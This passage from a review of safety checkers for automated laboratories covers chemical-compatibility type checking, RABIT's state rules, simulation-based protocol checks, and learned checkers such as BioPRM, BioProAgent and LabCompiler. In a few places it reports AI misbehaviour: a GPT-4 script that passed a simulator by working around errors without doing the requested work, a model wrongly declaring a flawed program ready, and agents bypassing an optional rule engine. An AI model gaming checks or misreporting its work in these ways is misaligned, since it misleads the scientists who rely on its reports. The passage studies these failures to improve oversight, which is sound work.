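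Ott and colleagues acknowledge that their checker covers only reactivity groups, and they call adding temperature, acidity, volume and concentration a natural next step. They suggest dividing each property into ranges such as low, medium and high. Three ranges for each of the four properties would increase the number of types from 68 to 5,508 and the number of pairs from 2,346 to about 15 million. Someone would have to supply a verdict for each pair, and Ott and colleagues say that available chemical databases do not report these properties.

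The worksheet also predicts reactions only between pairs of chemicals. AIChE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet*, last updated in August 2024, warns that three or more substances may react in ways that these predictions miss. Its example is a pair of chemicals that barely react with each other until a third turns the mixture into an explosive. A NOAA fact sheet adds that the worksheet does not predict catalytic interactions, in which one substance speeds up a reaction between others.

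BioScript partly makes up for this. A droplet keeps the groups of everything that went into it and of the predicted products, so the compiler compares a third reagent with all of them. The worksheet that Johnson and Farr describe could not do this, since it did not predict products. But each comparison is still between two groups, and the table has no entry for a reaction that needs three substances at once. AIChE considers such reactions relatively uncommon in nature, apart from the catalysed reactions of living organisms. That exception deserves some attention in a language for biochemistry, although most enzyme reactions are not hazardous.

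The invented solubility program shows how little of a protocol the table covers. A BioScript-style check would only compare the groups of the solid with those of ethanol. It would not cover heating a capped vial, opening the door of the dosing device or balancing the centrifuge.

### Why harmless mixtures fail the check

The table that misses these hazards also rules out harmless mixtures, because in the method Ott and colleagues describe, one incompatible pair of chemicals rules out every other pair from the same two groups. With 9,800 chemicals in 68 groups, an average group has at least 144 members, so a typical pair of groups covers more than 20,000 pairs of chemicals.

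The evidence for marking a pair can also be thin. Johnson and Farr say that two documented reactions are usually enough to mark two groups as hazardous together. They included the smallest molecules of each group among its representatives, such as methanol for the alcohols, because these are often the most reactive. They also kept undocumented warnings from older versions unless they found a compelling reason to remove them. Of the 540 pairs with a hazard in version 2.0, only 297 had a citation supporting at least one warning. Johnson and Farr admit that this leads to a high rate of false positives, some of which seem nonsensical to users.

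This is sensible for an emergency responder looking at two leaking drums, who loses little by keeping them apart. It is more awkward in a compiler that stops the program from running. When a warning is doubtful, Johnson and Farr recommend reading the documentation and deciding whether the cited reactions are relevant. The only equivalent of that step in BioScript's compiler is the override.

Chemicals that belong to several groups can make matters worse. The worksheet classes acrolein as both an aldehyde and an unsaturated hydrocarbon. Suppose acrolein is incompatible with another chemical only because acrolein is an aldehyde. BioScript's method, as described, would also mark unsaturated hydrocarbons, though most are not aldehydes, as hazardous with that chemical's groups. Since a droplet never loses a group, each new reagent has to be compatible with a longer list of groups than the one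 before.

Ott and colleagues' own rejected program is probably a false alarm. They explain the rejection by saying that mixing water with acetonitrile creates hydrogen cyanide, a poisonous gas. But chemists routinely use mixtures of water and acetonitrile in liquid chromatography, a standard way of separating substances, and the program only holds its mixture at 20 °C. Acetonitrile has real hazards, being flammable and toxic, but mixing it with water at room temperature is not normally one of them. None of this contradicts the soundness proof, which permits any number of false alarms. (Other kinds of checker have measured false-alarm rates, but BioScript's 14 safe assays are too few to give one.)

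### Proving the wrong thing

BioScript has one specification, written by people, that applies to every program. Requirements such as "heat the sample gently" differ from one experiment to the next, so someone has to write a new specification each time. Language models can do this, but a valid proof is of little use if the specification does not match what the scientist meant.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested how often two models would derive the same formal requirements from the eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials, which set limits on things like age and body mass index. One model expressed the criteria as a formal condition in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The other model read the criteria without seeing the first model's limits and wrote a program to decide who was eligible. The verifier then tried to prove that the program matched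 the condition.

When one model, GPT-4.1-mini, played both parts, the proof succeeded for 59.3% of the trials that Maji could evaluate. With the strongest pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded for only 34.4%, and for 42.7% the two models had set contradictory limits. In the single-model test, agreement fell from 78.6% for texts with at most three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more, though only 13 trials were in that last category. A laboratory protocol can easily have more than eight limits.

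These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, because Maji had no answer key. Maji also told one model to read the text literally and the other to infer the clinical intent, so the instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. Agreement can also be misleading. In a preliminary test, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 proofs succeeded at the first attempt, but those proofs would have succeeded even if the list had been wrong.

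Two of the 144 successful proofs in the main experiment were valid but nearly worthless. In one, the second model's program called the first model's condition, so the verifier was comparing the condition with itself. In the other, the specification was so strict that no patient could satisfy it. Maji found both with extra checks, one of which altered specifications on purpose to test whether the verifier would detect the changes.

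*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for physical equipment, cites a larger gap from an older model. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of the results were well formed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

People can also choose the wrong specification. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents 50 verification tasks for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run equipment in factories and water plants. It includes pairs of programs from two public collections, with one legitimate and one sabotaged program in each pair. For programs that control water tanks, the obvious safety property concerns the valves, for example that the filling valve must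 stay shut when the tank is full.

Checking that property would have labelled every sabotaged program in both collections as safe. The saboteurs had left the valve logic alone and inserted an endless loop that makes the controller hang. The valve property still held, so a verifier would have been right to confirm it. Dantas and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the inserted code, and then adopted a different property, that the controller must finish each cycle.

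The verifiers performed well. One ran 45 of the benchmark's 83 program variants and gave the expected verdict on 43 and no verdict on the other two. But some verdicts changed when Dantas and colleagues moved programs that use timers or counters from one tool to another, because the tools model those components differently. A proof about a laboratory protocol could have the same problem if it involved waiting times, since two verifiers might model the end of a ten-minute incubation differently.

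Software can detect some empty specifications. *ESBMC-PLC (2026)* describes a check for properties that hold only because the situation they concern can never arise, such as a rule about a second pump in a program that never starts it. Of the 207 properties the check could examine, 2 were empty, and another 144 had forms it did not cover. Such a check would not have flagged the valve property, which was a meaningful statement about the valves but did not cover the sabotage. *PLCWorld (2026)*, which tests AI-written controller programs in simulated plants, likewise states that its safety score covers specified constraints under the conditions tested and is not a safety certification.

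### What a narrow proof is still good for

Proofs like BioScript's are still worth having because, if the table and labels are right, they rule out every error of a particular kind, including errors in parts of a program that no test has reached.

One of Ott and colleagues' examples copies DNA by heating and cooling a droplet 50 times. After each heating step, the program measures the droplet and adds more reagent if too much has evaporated. Because it may or may not add reagent in each cycle, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about a quadrillion, which is more than any laboratory could test. The type checker covers them all by examining the instructions inside the loop, because its rules require both outcomes of a decision to be acceptable.

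Part of the guarantee does not depend on the chemical table. The rule that a program cannot use the same fluid twice follows from the order of the instructions, so it holds even if the agencies have put a chemical in the wrong group. In a long program, it is easy to call for a sample that an earlier step has already mixed into something else, and the rule prevents this mistake.

The table also has an advantage over specifications that a model writes anew for each experiment. Li, Luo and colleagues observe that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and the boundaries of a robot's workspace, are easier to specify and enforce than the intent behind a new instruction. Chemical compatibility covers more than a speed limit does, but it is similarly stable. A chemist who corrects a wrong entry in the table improves the check for every later program.

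## Rules, simulators and the actual state of the laboratory

BioScript's compiler checks a program before the experiment starts, so it cannot detect that someone has filled the water reservoir with bleach. Other checkers keep a model of the laboratory that records details such as which doors are open, where each robot arm is and what each vial contains. They test every action against this model, and some update it from the instruments while the experiment runs. As long as the model matches the actual laboratory, they can catch mistakes that a chemical table does not cover, such as an arm reaching into a closed device.

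RABIT, the tool that Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab, is a good example because they published its rules, its failures and the work needed to set it up.

### Fifteen rules

The Hein Lab already had two kinds of protection. Many instruments have built-in limits, such as a maximum temperature for the hotplate, but a limit inside one device cannot prevent an accident involving two. An arm may reject coordinates that would drive it into the floor but accept ones that would drive it into another arm. Researchers also wrote checks into their own scripts, for example to reject any dose above 10 mg. These checks could cover more than the built-in limits, but they were scattered through the code and easy to leave out.

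RABIT puts such checks in one place. Wattoo and colleagues took its rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's existing scripts and its researchers, whose advice took precedence when the sources conflicted. They derived 11 general rules that should apply in most laboratories and 4 specific to the Hein Lab.

The general rules require a device's door to be open before an arm enters and to stay open while the arm is inside. A heater or shaker may start only if it holds a non-empty container, and no setting may exceed the device's threshold. The local rules are more specific. Liquid may go into a container only if the container already holds a solid, and a vial may enter the centrifuge only if a red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

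RABIT's general rules refer to types of equipment rather than individual instruments. The four types are containers, robot arms, dosing systems and "action devices", which do things like heat, stir or shake. Each type has a set of state variables, such as whether a door is open or a gripper is holding something. Each action has preconditions, as well as postconditions that should hold once it ends. For example, after an arm moves into a device, the model records the arm as being inside.

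These rules would catch several mistakes in the invented solubility program, such as forgetting to cap the vial before the centrifuge step. But none of the 15 rules forbids heating a capped vial, because they mention stoppers only for transfers and the centrifuge.

### How RABIT checks a command

RABIT intercepts the commands that a script sends to the instruments and deals with them one at a time:

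1. When RABIT starts, it reads the current state of the devices.
2. When the script issues a command, RABIT tests the command's preconditions against that state. If one fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user.
3. If the command moves an arm, RABIT simulates the arm's path and looks for collisions. Without a simulator, it checks only that the destination is free.
4. RABIT uses the postconditions to work out what the new state should be, then lets the command run.
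5. RABIT reads the devices again. If their actual state differs from the expected one, it reports a malfunction and stops. Otherwise, the actual state becomes the starting point for the next command.

The fifth step is the one a check before the run cannot perform. If a motor jams and a door stays shut after the command to open it, RABIT can detect this before the arm moves. But the comparison covers only what the devices can report.

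The third step needed extra work because the manufacturer's simulator for the Hein Lab's arm, though accurate, does not include any other equipment or detect the arm hitting a wall or its own mounting platform. Wattoo and colleagues added the other devices to the simulation as rectangular boxes.

### Sixteen unsafe changes

Testing a tool like RABIT risks breaking expensive equipment, so Wattoo and colleagues built a cheap copy of the laboratory with two educational robot arms and devices made from cardboard and toys. They first broke each rule on purpose, either in this copy or in the simulator, and RABIT caught every violation. This shows that RABIT applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules cover enough.

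For a harder test, Wattoo and colleagues asked a collaborator to behave like a naive programmer and introduce bugs into working scripts. The collaborator could change, delete or reorder commands but could not move any equipment. RABIT initially caught 8 of the 16 potentially unsafe changes. It caught 12 after they modified it, and 13, or 81%, after they added the simulator. RABIT raised no false alarms during any of the testing.

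The misses had several different causes:

- **Two arms collided.** Each arm used its own coordinate system, so RABIT could not tell how close they were. Converting both to a shared system left an average error of 3 cm. Wattoo and colleagues instead added a rule that only one arm may move at a time while the other rests in a known position. Alternatively, a virtual wall can keep the arms apart.
- **A vial hit the platform.** The collaborator had lowered a pickup height from 0.10 to 0.08. RABIT stopped the arm when its gripper was empty, but when the gripper held a vial, the vial hit the platform first. RABIT's model had not allowed for the extra length, and Wattoo and colleagues corrected it.
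- **An experiment ran without its vial.** The collaborator had deleted the command to pick the vial up. RABIT has a precondition that an arm must be holding something before it can put it down, but the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera was watching it. RABIT still could not catch this mistake after the modifications.
- **An arm skipped a move.** One of the arms silently ignored a position that it could not reach. This can be dangerous if the skipped move was a detour around an obstacle. RABIT caught the problem only when Wattoo and colleagues replayed it in the simulator.

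They also graded the 16 changes by the damage each could have done. These are the results for the modified version of RABIT without the simulator:

| Possible damage | Changes | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the platform or cheap objects nearby | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT caught all six of the most expensive mistakes, which is encouraging. But the scale has no category for injuring a person, and RABIT does not track where people are.

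Wattoo and colleagues warn that the detection rate is not RABIT's chance of catching unsafe behaviour in real use. Even if the 16 changes had been a random sample of real mistakes, catching 13 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 96% for the true rate. The sample was not random, because one person made up all the changes. The two later figures are also too high as estimates, because Wattoo and colleagues had already seen which changes RABIT missed when they modified it. The first figure, 8 out of 16, is a better guide to how RABIT handles mistakes that its designers did not anticipate. RABIT raised no false alarms, but nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate without knowing how many harmless commands it checked.

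### Describing the laboratory to the checker

The test with 16 changes also assumed that RABIT's description of the laboratory was correct. Someone has to type that description into configuration files, and Wattoo and colleagues watched a Hein Lab researcher do this. After 30 minutes of training, the researcher took about three hours to enter the devices and one custom rule. Wattoo and colleagues then spent about four hours debugging the entries before RABIT could run an experiment.

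One of the errors was a minus sign where a location needed a plus. An error like this puts a position in the wrong part of the model, so RABIT would apply its rules to the wrong coordinates and could block a harmless movement or allow a collision. A few formatting errors also made RABIT misread information about the devices. Wattoo and colleagues suggest that a better editor and a stricter file format could have prevented some of these errors.

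An error-free description can still be too simple. RABIT treats every device as a box, but the researcher pointed out that a centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere and that the laboratory's shaker has a bump on top. RABIT also allows only one command per action, so the researcher had to choose between commands for moving the arm. Wattoo and colleagues visited a second laboratory at the university and concluded that most of its devices would fit RABIT's four types. One exception was an X-ray instrument with several functions, which they would have to describe as several devices.

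Once RABIT was working, it caught every unsafe action that the researcher tried. The researcher said they would recommend it for training new students and for setting up or changing experiments, but that they could not have set up RABIT without help.

### What a simulated laboratory catches

RABIT simulates one arm movement at a time. PRISM, a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, runs the whole protocol in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory, before any real robot moves. The same control software runs both laboratories, and only the connections to the robots differ. The simulation checks for unexpected collisions, objects that are missing when an arm reaches for them, and positions a robot cannot reach. If it finds a problem, it sends a description in English to the language model that wrote the protocol, and the model tries again.

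*PRISM* reports a design and a few measurements. Six language models from 2025 each wrote a robot program for PCR, a method of copying DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Five of the six left out the steps for opening the heating machine and the plate reader before inserting a plate. GPT-5 produced a valid program at the first attempt, and the other five needed two or three attempts to pass the simulation. Two models corrected a mistake only where the simulation had reported it, so the next run found the same mistake elsewhere in the program.

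The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan for processing two plates and asked it to review its own program without the simulator. The model found that both plates would be in the plate reader at once, rearranged the steps, and eventually declared the program ready. But the program still included steps that would push plates into closed machines, and it turned some plates the wrong way round. This was one model on one task, but it suggests that the simulator caught errors the model would not have found by rereading.

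The third program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, passed every simulated check but did not peel the seal off the plate before reading it, which the plate reader needs for correct results. PRISM missed the error because it does not simulate liquids, chemistry or biology. A researcher noticed it, and the model then added the step. PRISM's developers require a person to review every protocol that passes the simulation, partly because a model may make the experiment scientifically invalid while fixing a collision.

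The developers successfully ran one PCR protocol on the real robots, and DNA multiplied in the test wells but not in the controls. They checked a second protocol, for staining and photographing cells, only on a computer because the laboratory lacked some of the equipment. They did not measure how often the simulator passes faulty protocols or rejects sound ones. They also positioned the virtual robots by eye and moved them only between predefined positions, so the simulation might well miss an arm that is a few millimetres out of place.

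### Limits on a changing state

A simulation before the run cannot prevent a real hotplate from overheating later. *Safe-SDL* proposes a design for enforcing limits throughout the experiment. It defines measures such as a false-positive rate but gives no values for them, and it leaves results from real deployments to future versions. The mathematics is still useful because it shows the assumptions such a checker depends on.

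Safe-SDL borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. In a laboratory, the conditions become limits on the state *x*, a list of every relevant temperature, pressure, position and quantity of material. The laboratory is within its operating boundaries if

```
cᵢ(x) ≤ 0   for every limit i
```

Suppose the ethanol in the invented program must stay at least 10 °C below its boiling point of about 78 °C. The limit is then *T* − 68 ≤ 0, where *T* is the liquid's temperature in °C. The left-hand side is −18 at 50 °C, which meets the limit, and +22 at 90 °C, which violates it.

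A limit like this may come into play too late, because a vial can go on warming after the hotplate switches off. Safe-SDL therefore adds a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the state can approach the boundary. If *h* = 68 − *T* is the remaining margin, the rule could be

```
dh/dt ≥ −γh
```

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In other words, the temperature may rise no faster than γ(68 − *T*). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the ethanol may warm by 2 °C per minute at 48 °C but by only 0.2 °C per minute at 66 °C. If an AI agent asks for faster heating, the controller uses the nearest setting that obeys the rule. As long as the vial starts below 68 °C and the rule always holds, it will never exceed that temperature.

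Keeping to the rule requires an accurate thermometer and an accurate model of how the vial heats up. The controller must also have enough influence over the temperature, and it may not with an ordinary hotplate, which can stop heating a vial but cannot actively cool it. If the state does not record whether the vial is capped, no limit can depend on that.

Safe-SDL would also simulate each operation just before running it. The operation would go ahead only if the entire predicted path stayed within the limits, and sensors would then confirm the result. In the paper's example, an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once, and the simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C. The safety software blocks the operation, then accepts the agent's revised plan to add the catalyst over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but does not name the reaction,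 and the 300 °C is a prediction.

According to Safe-SDL, a simulation used in this way must be accurate enough that safe behaviour in the simulation guarantees safe behaviour in reality, and fast enough to use in real time. Safe-SDL proposes using simple models for routine operations and detailed ones for risky operations. The system would also compare predictions with sensor readings and restrict operations if the two differed too much. This seems reasonable for familiar reactions. New reactions are often the reason for building such a laboratory, but there may be too little data to model them accurately. For these, the paper recommends cautious assumptions about how much heat they could release.

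### When the room differs from the model

A program can be correct in every line and still be unsafe because of the state of the laboratory. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A plate sealer stays hot after it finishes, so a program that immediately hands over to a person could cause a burn. Whether it is safe to spin an infectious sample may depend on whether someone has sealed the rotor, which the centrifuge's software typically does not report. An incubator whose calibration has lapsed may display the right temperature while the chamber is at a different one, and a comparison like RABIT's would then find that the expected and reported states matched.

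Their proposed system checks an experiment twice. Before the run, a compiler checks settings, the order of steps and what each device can do. During the run, the software checks requests against a shared record of the laboratory's state. For example, it allows a request to heat something to 80 °C only if the heater is free, the temperature is within the heater's safe range and its calibration supports the request. If a message is lost and a device does not reply to a command, the device may have carried out all, part or none of the command, so the software has to reconcile its record with the device's actual state before trying again.

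The safety features of this system have also been designed but not tested. Yang and colleagues used the system in a University of Michigan battery laboratory to measure how well a salt solution conducts electricity at six concentrations. The results agreed with earlier studies, which is good evidence that the software can run the instruments. But Yang and colleagues do not report how many unsafe or faulty actions the checks caught.

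Other recent systems differ in how much of their model comes from measurement. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes a robot arm that an AI agent controls through a separate program with fixed safety checks. This program rejects a movement if the starting position in the agent's request is more than 2° away from the arm's real joint angles, so the agent cannot be badly wrong about where the arm is. But the program checks for collisions using boxes that the agent itself sends with the request. If the agent leaves out a bottle, the program may let the arm hit it.

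*LabEvolver* (2026) describes a check on whether each action makes sense at that point in the experiment. For example, the system will not pick up a pH meter while the arm is holding a test tube. *LabGuard* (2026) describes monitors that test actions against a live record of what each container holds. Both need the record to stay accurate after many steps, and an early error can affect every later check.

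Some designs allow for an out-of-date record. In Zhang and colleagues' proposal, a missing or outdated sensor reading blocks an action, and a prediction that the action will be safe does not count as proof. When Möller and colleagues' software restarts, it compares its saved record with what is actually running. If the previous process died in the middle of a campaign, the software puts the robot into an error state and does not resume the experiment.

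Mistakes about the current state happen in practice. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) lists the requests that automatic checks refused or deferred in a real campaign, in which an agent made 465 tool calls. Three were attempts to queue a sample that was already queued, three were repeats of an identical call, and two were conflicting claims on the same instrument. All of these requests could have been chemically sound, but the state of the campaign did not allow them.

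Even an up-to-date reading can be misleading. Safe-SDL describes a synthesis in which an AI-directed system made both the intended product and an unwanted by-product with the same mass. The system's mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, did not initially distinguish the two, so the system recorded a success and went on to the next steps, which produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement that does not rely on mass.

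### How far a simulated pass carries over

Li, Luo and colleagues found in their November 2026 survey that researchers rarely measure how likely a program that works in simulation is to work in reality. The few results they collected vary widely.

Sun and colleagues rebuilt eight robot tasks in simulation and developed a program for each. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials (90%) and 62 of 80 real ones (78%). In another study, programs that had solved 10 tasks in simulation also solved 8 of them on the real robot. Ng and colleagues tested a controller for robotic endoscopy that had looked promising on recorded data. It failed all 16 physical attempts at insertion, and each attempt ended in an emergency stop. The team then gave a coding agent the results of real attempts, and successes rose from 2 to 17 out of 21 over four versions.

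These were not chemistry experiments, so the percentages may not apply to a laboratory. They also measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which robot controllers completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18–28% of attempts.

One of the survey's examples comes from laboratory work. In 2023, Inagaki and colleagues had GPT-4 write scripts for a liquid-handling robot and sent it any errors from the manufacturer's simulator, for up to five rounds. When the task was to change the liquid around growing cells, GPT-4 wrote a script that passed the simulator in 12 of 17 sessions. In a test with a longer protocol, one script ran without errors only because GPT-4 had worked around them, and the script did not perform the requested operations. This can happen whenever a model keeps revising a program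 until it passes, because the simulator checks for errors, not whether the program still carries out the experiment the scientist wanted.

The simulator's test of success can be wrong too. An audit of seven robot benchmarks found 22 bugs, including a test that counted a bottle knocked off a table as placed in a bin. Correcting the bugs raised one method's success rate on a set of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first.

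Results from real trials are better evidence than simulated ones, but they can also go out of date. Li, Luo and colleagues describe a case from Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which a robot's control software succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the researchers reran the software from the same starting conditions, and it failed all 8 trials. If its chance of success had still been 65%, the probability of 8 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400.

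## Language models and other learned checkers

The checkers described so far rely on information that somebody wrote down, such as an entry in a chemical table or a precondition for moving a robot arm. That information doesn't cover many ordinary mistakes. In the invented solubility program, nobody is likely to have written a rule that this solid needs an hour of heating instead of ten minutes. A chemist who has read hundreds of similar procedures might still find ten minutes suspiciously short, and a model trained on those procedures might flag it too. But nobody can offer a proof like BioScript's for such a model.

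### How a learned checker reaches a verdict

The simplest method is to give a general-purpose language model the protocol and ask whether anything is wrong with it. The answer depends on the prompt and on patterns in the text the model learned from. Some systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, such as safety guidance on the equipment. Others have a second model review the first one's work.

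Developers can also train a model specifically for checking. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, describe a "process reward model" for biology protocols, meaning a model that scores each step of a piece of work and not just the result. BioPRM starts from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model already adapted for writing protocols. It reads the scientific question and the complete protocol. At the end of each step, it takes the language model's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects everything up to that point, and joins it to the state at the end of the whole protocol. A final layer turns these numbers into two more, *e* for "error" and *c* for "correct", and the step's score is

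```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(c − e))
```

If *e* and *c* are equal, *p* is 0.5. BioPRM flags the step if *p* is at least 0.761, so *e* must exceed *c* by about 1.16. A similar calculation scores the whole protocol, with a threshold of 0.706.

During training, software compares the model's scores with the right answers and adjusts the model to bring the scores closer to them. No part of the model's calculation corresponds to a rule like "do not heat a capped vial". A protocol that resembles faulty training examples tends to get a high score, even if nobody listed its combination of materials and steps. But nobody can say in advance how close the resemblance has to be.

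A learned checker such as BioPRM gives no guarantee, because a soundness proof needs an explicit specification and BioPRM has only a collection of labelled examples. Its mistakes are also harder to fix, because there is no table entry to correct. BioPRM's developers would have to retrain it and then test whether the change had made something else worse.

Lower thresholds would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. Shao and colleagues chose the thresholds that best balanced precision and recall on a separate set of protocols. This criterion gives equal weight to a mistake that spoils a sample and one that starts a fire.

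### BioPRM's results

To train BioPRM, Shao and colleagues needed thousands of faulty protocols with the faults marked, but no suitable collection existed. They took published protocols from three sources and used language models to convert them to a standard structure and plant errors in them. About half of the 22,423 protocols in the training set were faulty. Each faulty step had one of four labels: a wrong operation, a wrong material, a wrong setting, or a wrong "state", meaning the step relies on something that earlier steps have not established or have used up.

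Two people with biological expertise reviewed each protocol the team had collected itself, without seeing the labels. The protocols from the third source, an existing dataset called SciRecipe, went through automated checks but no further human review.

In a second stage of training, BioPRM learned from 10,586 pairs of protocols that differed only in one detail of one step. The aim was to make it score the faulty version of that step higher than the sound one.

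The test set had 2,649 protocols of at most seven steps each. The counts in this table follow from the rates that Shao and colleagues report:

| | Faulty and caught | Faulty and missed | Sound but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole protocols | 1,038 of 1,304 (79.6%) | 266 | 126 of 1,345 (9.4%) |
| Single steps | 943 of 1,342 (70.3%) | 399 | 167 of 10,359 (1.6%) |

BioPRM did worst on state errors, such as sealing a plate before adding the liquid. It found and correctly labelled only 102 of 208 (49%), probably in part because state errors made up less than a tenth of the faulty steps it trained on. RABIT's preconditions handle errors of this kind well, so combining the two kinds of checker could help.

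General-purpose models raised far more false alarms than BioPRM or missed far more errors. GPT-6-luna caught 75% of the faulty protocols but also flagged 43% of the sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 76% and flagged 50%. Qwen3.8-flash-next flagged 9.5% of the sound protocols, almost the same share as BioPRM, but caught only 51% of the faulty ones.

Unlike the general models, BioPRM had trained on more than 11,000 faulty protocols made in the same way as those in the test, which gave it an advantage. Most of the general models also had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning. The results show that a small specialised model can learn to recognise a particular family of planted errors, but not how well it recognises the errors people make. One of the published examples involves computer analysis rather than laboratory work. A language model changed an instruction so that a program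 would compare a draft genome with itself instead of with the sequencing data.

Shao and colleagues say the next tests should cover natural errors and longer procedures. They also say that BioPRM's scores do not replace expert review or laboratory safety procedures, and that checking the text does not certify that an experiment will succeed or run properly.

### A language model inside fixed rules

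In another approach, a language model proposes steps and ordinary software controls what happens next. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can move between stages only as a fixed table allows. A language model drafts a protocol and is then prompted to check it for missing controls and other scientific problems. The model then turns the draft into code, and a rule engine compares every operation with a registry of limits for 22 instruments. If the code breaks a limit, the table sends the model back to fix it, and the model cannot skip this stage.

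In tests on 41 short experiments, BioProAgent scored 95.6% for "physical compliance". ReAct, a widely used design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, scored 21.0%. ReAct had access to the same rule engine but often did not call it. Laboratories should therefore probably make the check compulsory instead of leaving it to the agent.

The figure of 95.6% is easy to misread as the share of programs that were safe. In fact, each program gets a score:

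```
compliance = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × critical errors − 0.05 × warnings)
```

A program with one critical error, such as a speed above the centrifuge's maximum, still scores 80%. BioProAgent's average score was 4.4 points short of perfect. Over 41 programs, that shortfall is equivalent to nine critical errors, 36 warnings, or a mixture of the two.

A high score does not mean that a program is good, either. When Liu and colleagues asked five language models for the code without an agent, the models scored between 97.1% and 99.6%, higher than BioProAgent. Liu and colleagues explain that these models wrote cautious, simple code that got many of the settings wrong. The formula would give a program that did nothing a score of 100%. BioProAgent's settings matched the intended experiment much better, scoring 0.61 against 0.29 for the same model without the agent, although a language model judged the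 match.

ReAct's low score may not mean its programs were dangerous. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues planted faults in 30 programs and asked each agent to repair them. The faulty programs scored 78.2% before repair, but ReAct and two other plain agents each finished with 0%. Scores that low probably reflect missing or unreadable code more than new hazards. One of the agents had put apologies into its code, which the rule engine could not parse.

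BioProAgent repaired 27 of the 30 programs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, repaired 28 without the fixed stages, so better models may need less help with this task. In one repair, BioProAgent reduced a centrifuge setting from 25,000 g to the permitted maximum of 15,000 g. The lower setting protects the rotor, but if the sample needs 25,000 g to separate, the experiment will fail, and the right repair would have been to use a different centrifuge.

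Compliance covers instrument limits and some rules about order, such as not adding liquid to a sealed plate, but not whether the experiment makes sense or whether the right liquid is in the right bottle. Liu and colleagues say the chance of an unsafe action is close to zero, but only if the registry contains every physical constraint and the software has matched each instruction to the right device. They tested all of this in simulation.

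### Finding a defect is easier than repairing it

LabCompiler's first stage looks for defects in a written protocol and tries to fix them before anything becomes code. If a repair fails an automated review, a language model tries again, up to 12 times. Li and colleagues tested this stage on 2,000 protocols, each with one planted defect. They also gave it a memory of lessons from 400 other faulty protocols. With this memory, it produced these results:

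| Planted defect | Type correctly identified | Repair score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Wrong setting or reagent | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between two steps | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | 64.2% | 35.3 |

Judges gave each LabCompiler repair 2 points if it fully resolved the defect, 1 if it was partly right and 0 if it failed. Li and colleagues then rescaled the average to a scale of 0 to 100, so the repair score is not the percentage of protocols that LabCompiler repaired. The overall score of 54.0 could mean that 54% of the verdicts were 2s and the rest were 0s, or that only 8% were 2s and the rest were 1s.

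LabCompiler nearly always detected that a step was missing but was much worse at restoring the correct one. Some vague instructions may be impossible to repair from the text. If someone has replaced "add 500 µL" with "add an appropriate amount", the text no longer gives the volume, and the best response is to ask a person. Li and colleagues designed LabCompiler to leave such questions open when it lacks evidence, but scoring against a reference answer may not give credit for this.

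The results on real mistakes are more encouraging. Li and colleagues collected 259 faulty protocols written by teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and experts identified and corrected the main defect in each. LabCompiler identified the right type of defect in 76.8% of them and had a repair score of 55.5. The underlying language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the right type in 43.6% on its own and had a repair score of 39.5. None of the iGEM protocols had contributed to the memory, so the lessons from planted errors carried over to real ones. However, the experts had kept only protocols with one clear main defect, and other real protocols can be messier.

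Every protocol in both sets was faulty, so the test cannot show how often LabCompiler would "repair" a protocol without faults.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the repairs. Biologists rescored 30% of them without knowing which system had produced each one. Across all the tasks they checked, their average scores were within two points of the models' averages. This is good evidence that the models' averages are about right, but the models could still have differed from the biologists on individual repairs if their mistakes cancelled out in the average.

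Scores also depend heavily on how the question is asked. On 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols from LAB-Bench, an older benchmark, LabCompiler answered 86% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 83%. Choosing the right correction from a list, which a checker in a laboratory doesn't have, is much easier than noticing the problem and writing the correction.

### Are a second model's errors independent?

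Adding a second model as a reviewer sounds like a cheap way to catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of faulty protocols. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given faulty protocol 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same ones, the figure stays at 20% and the second checker adds nothing. In between, for two checkers with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *r* between their misses,

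```
both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)
```

With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, three times as many as independence would suggest.

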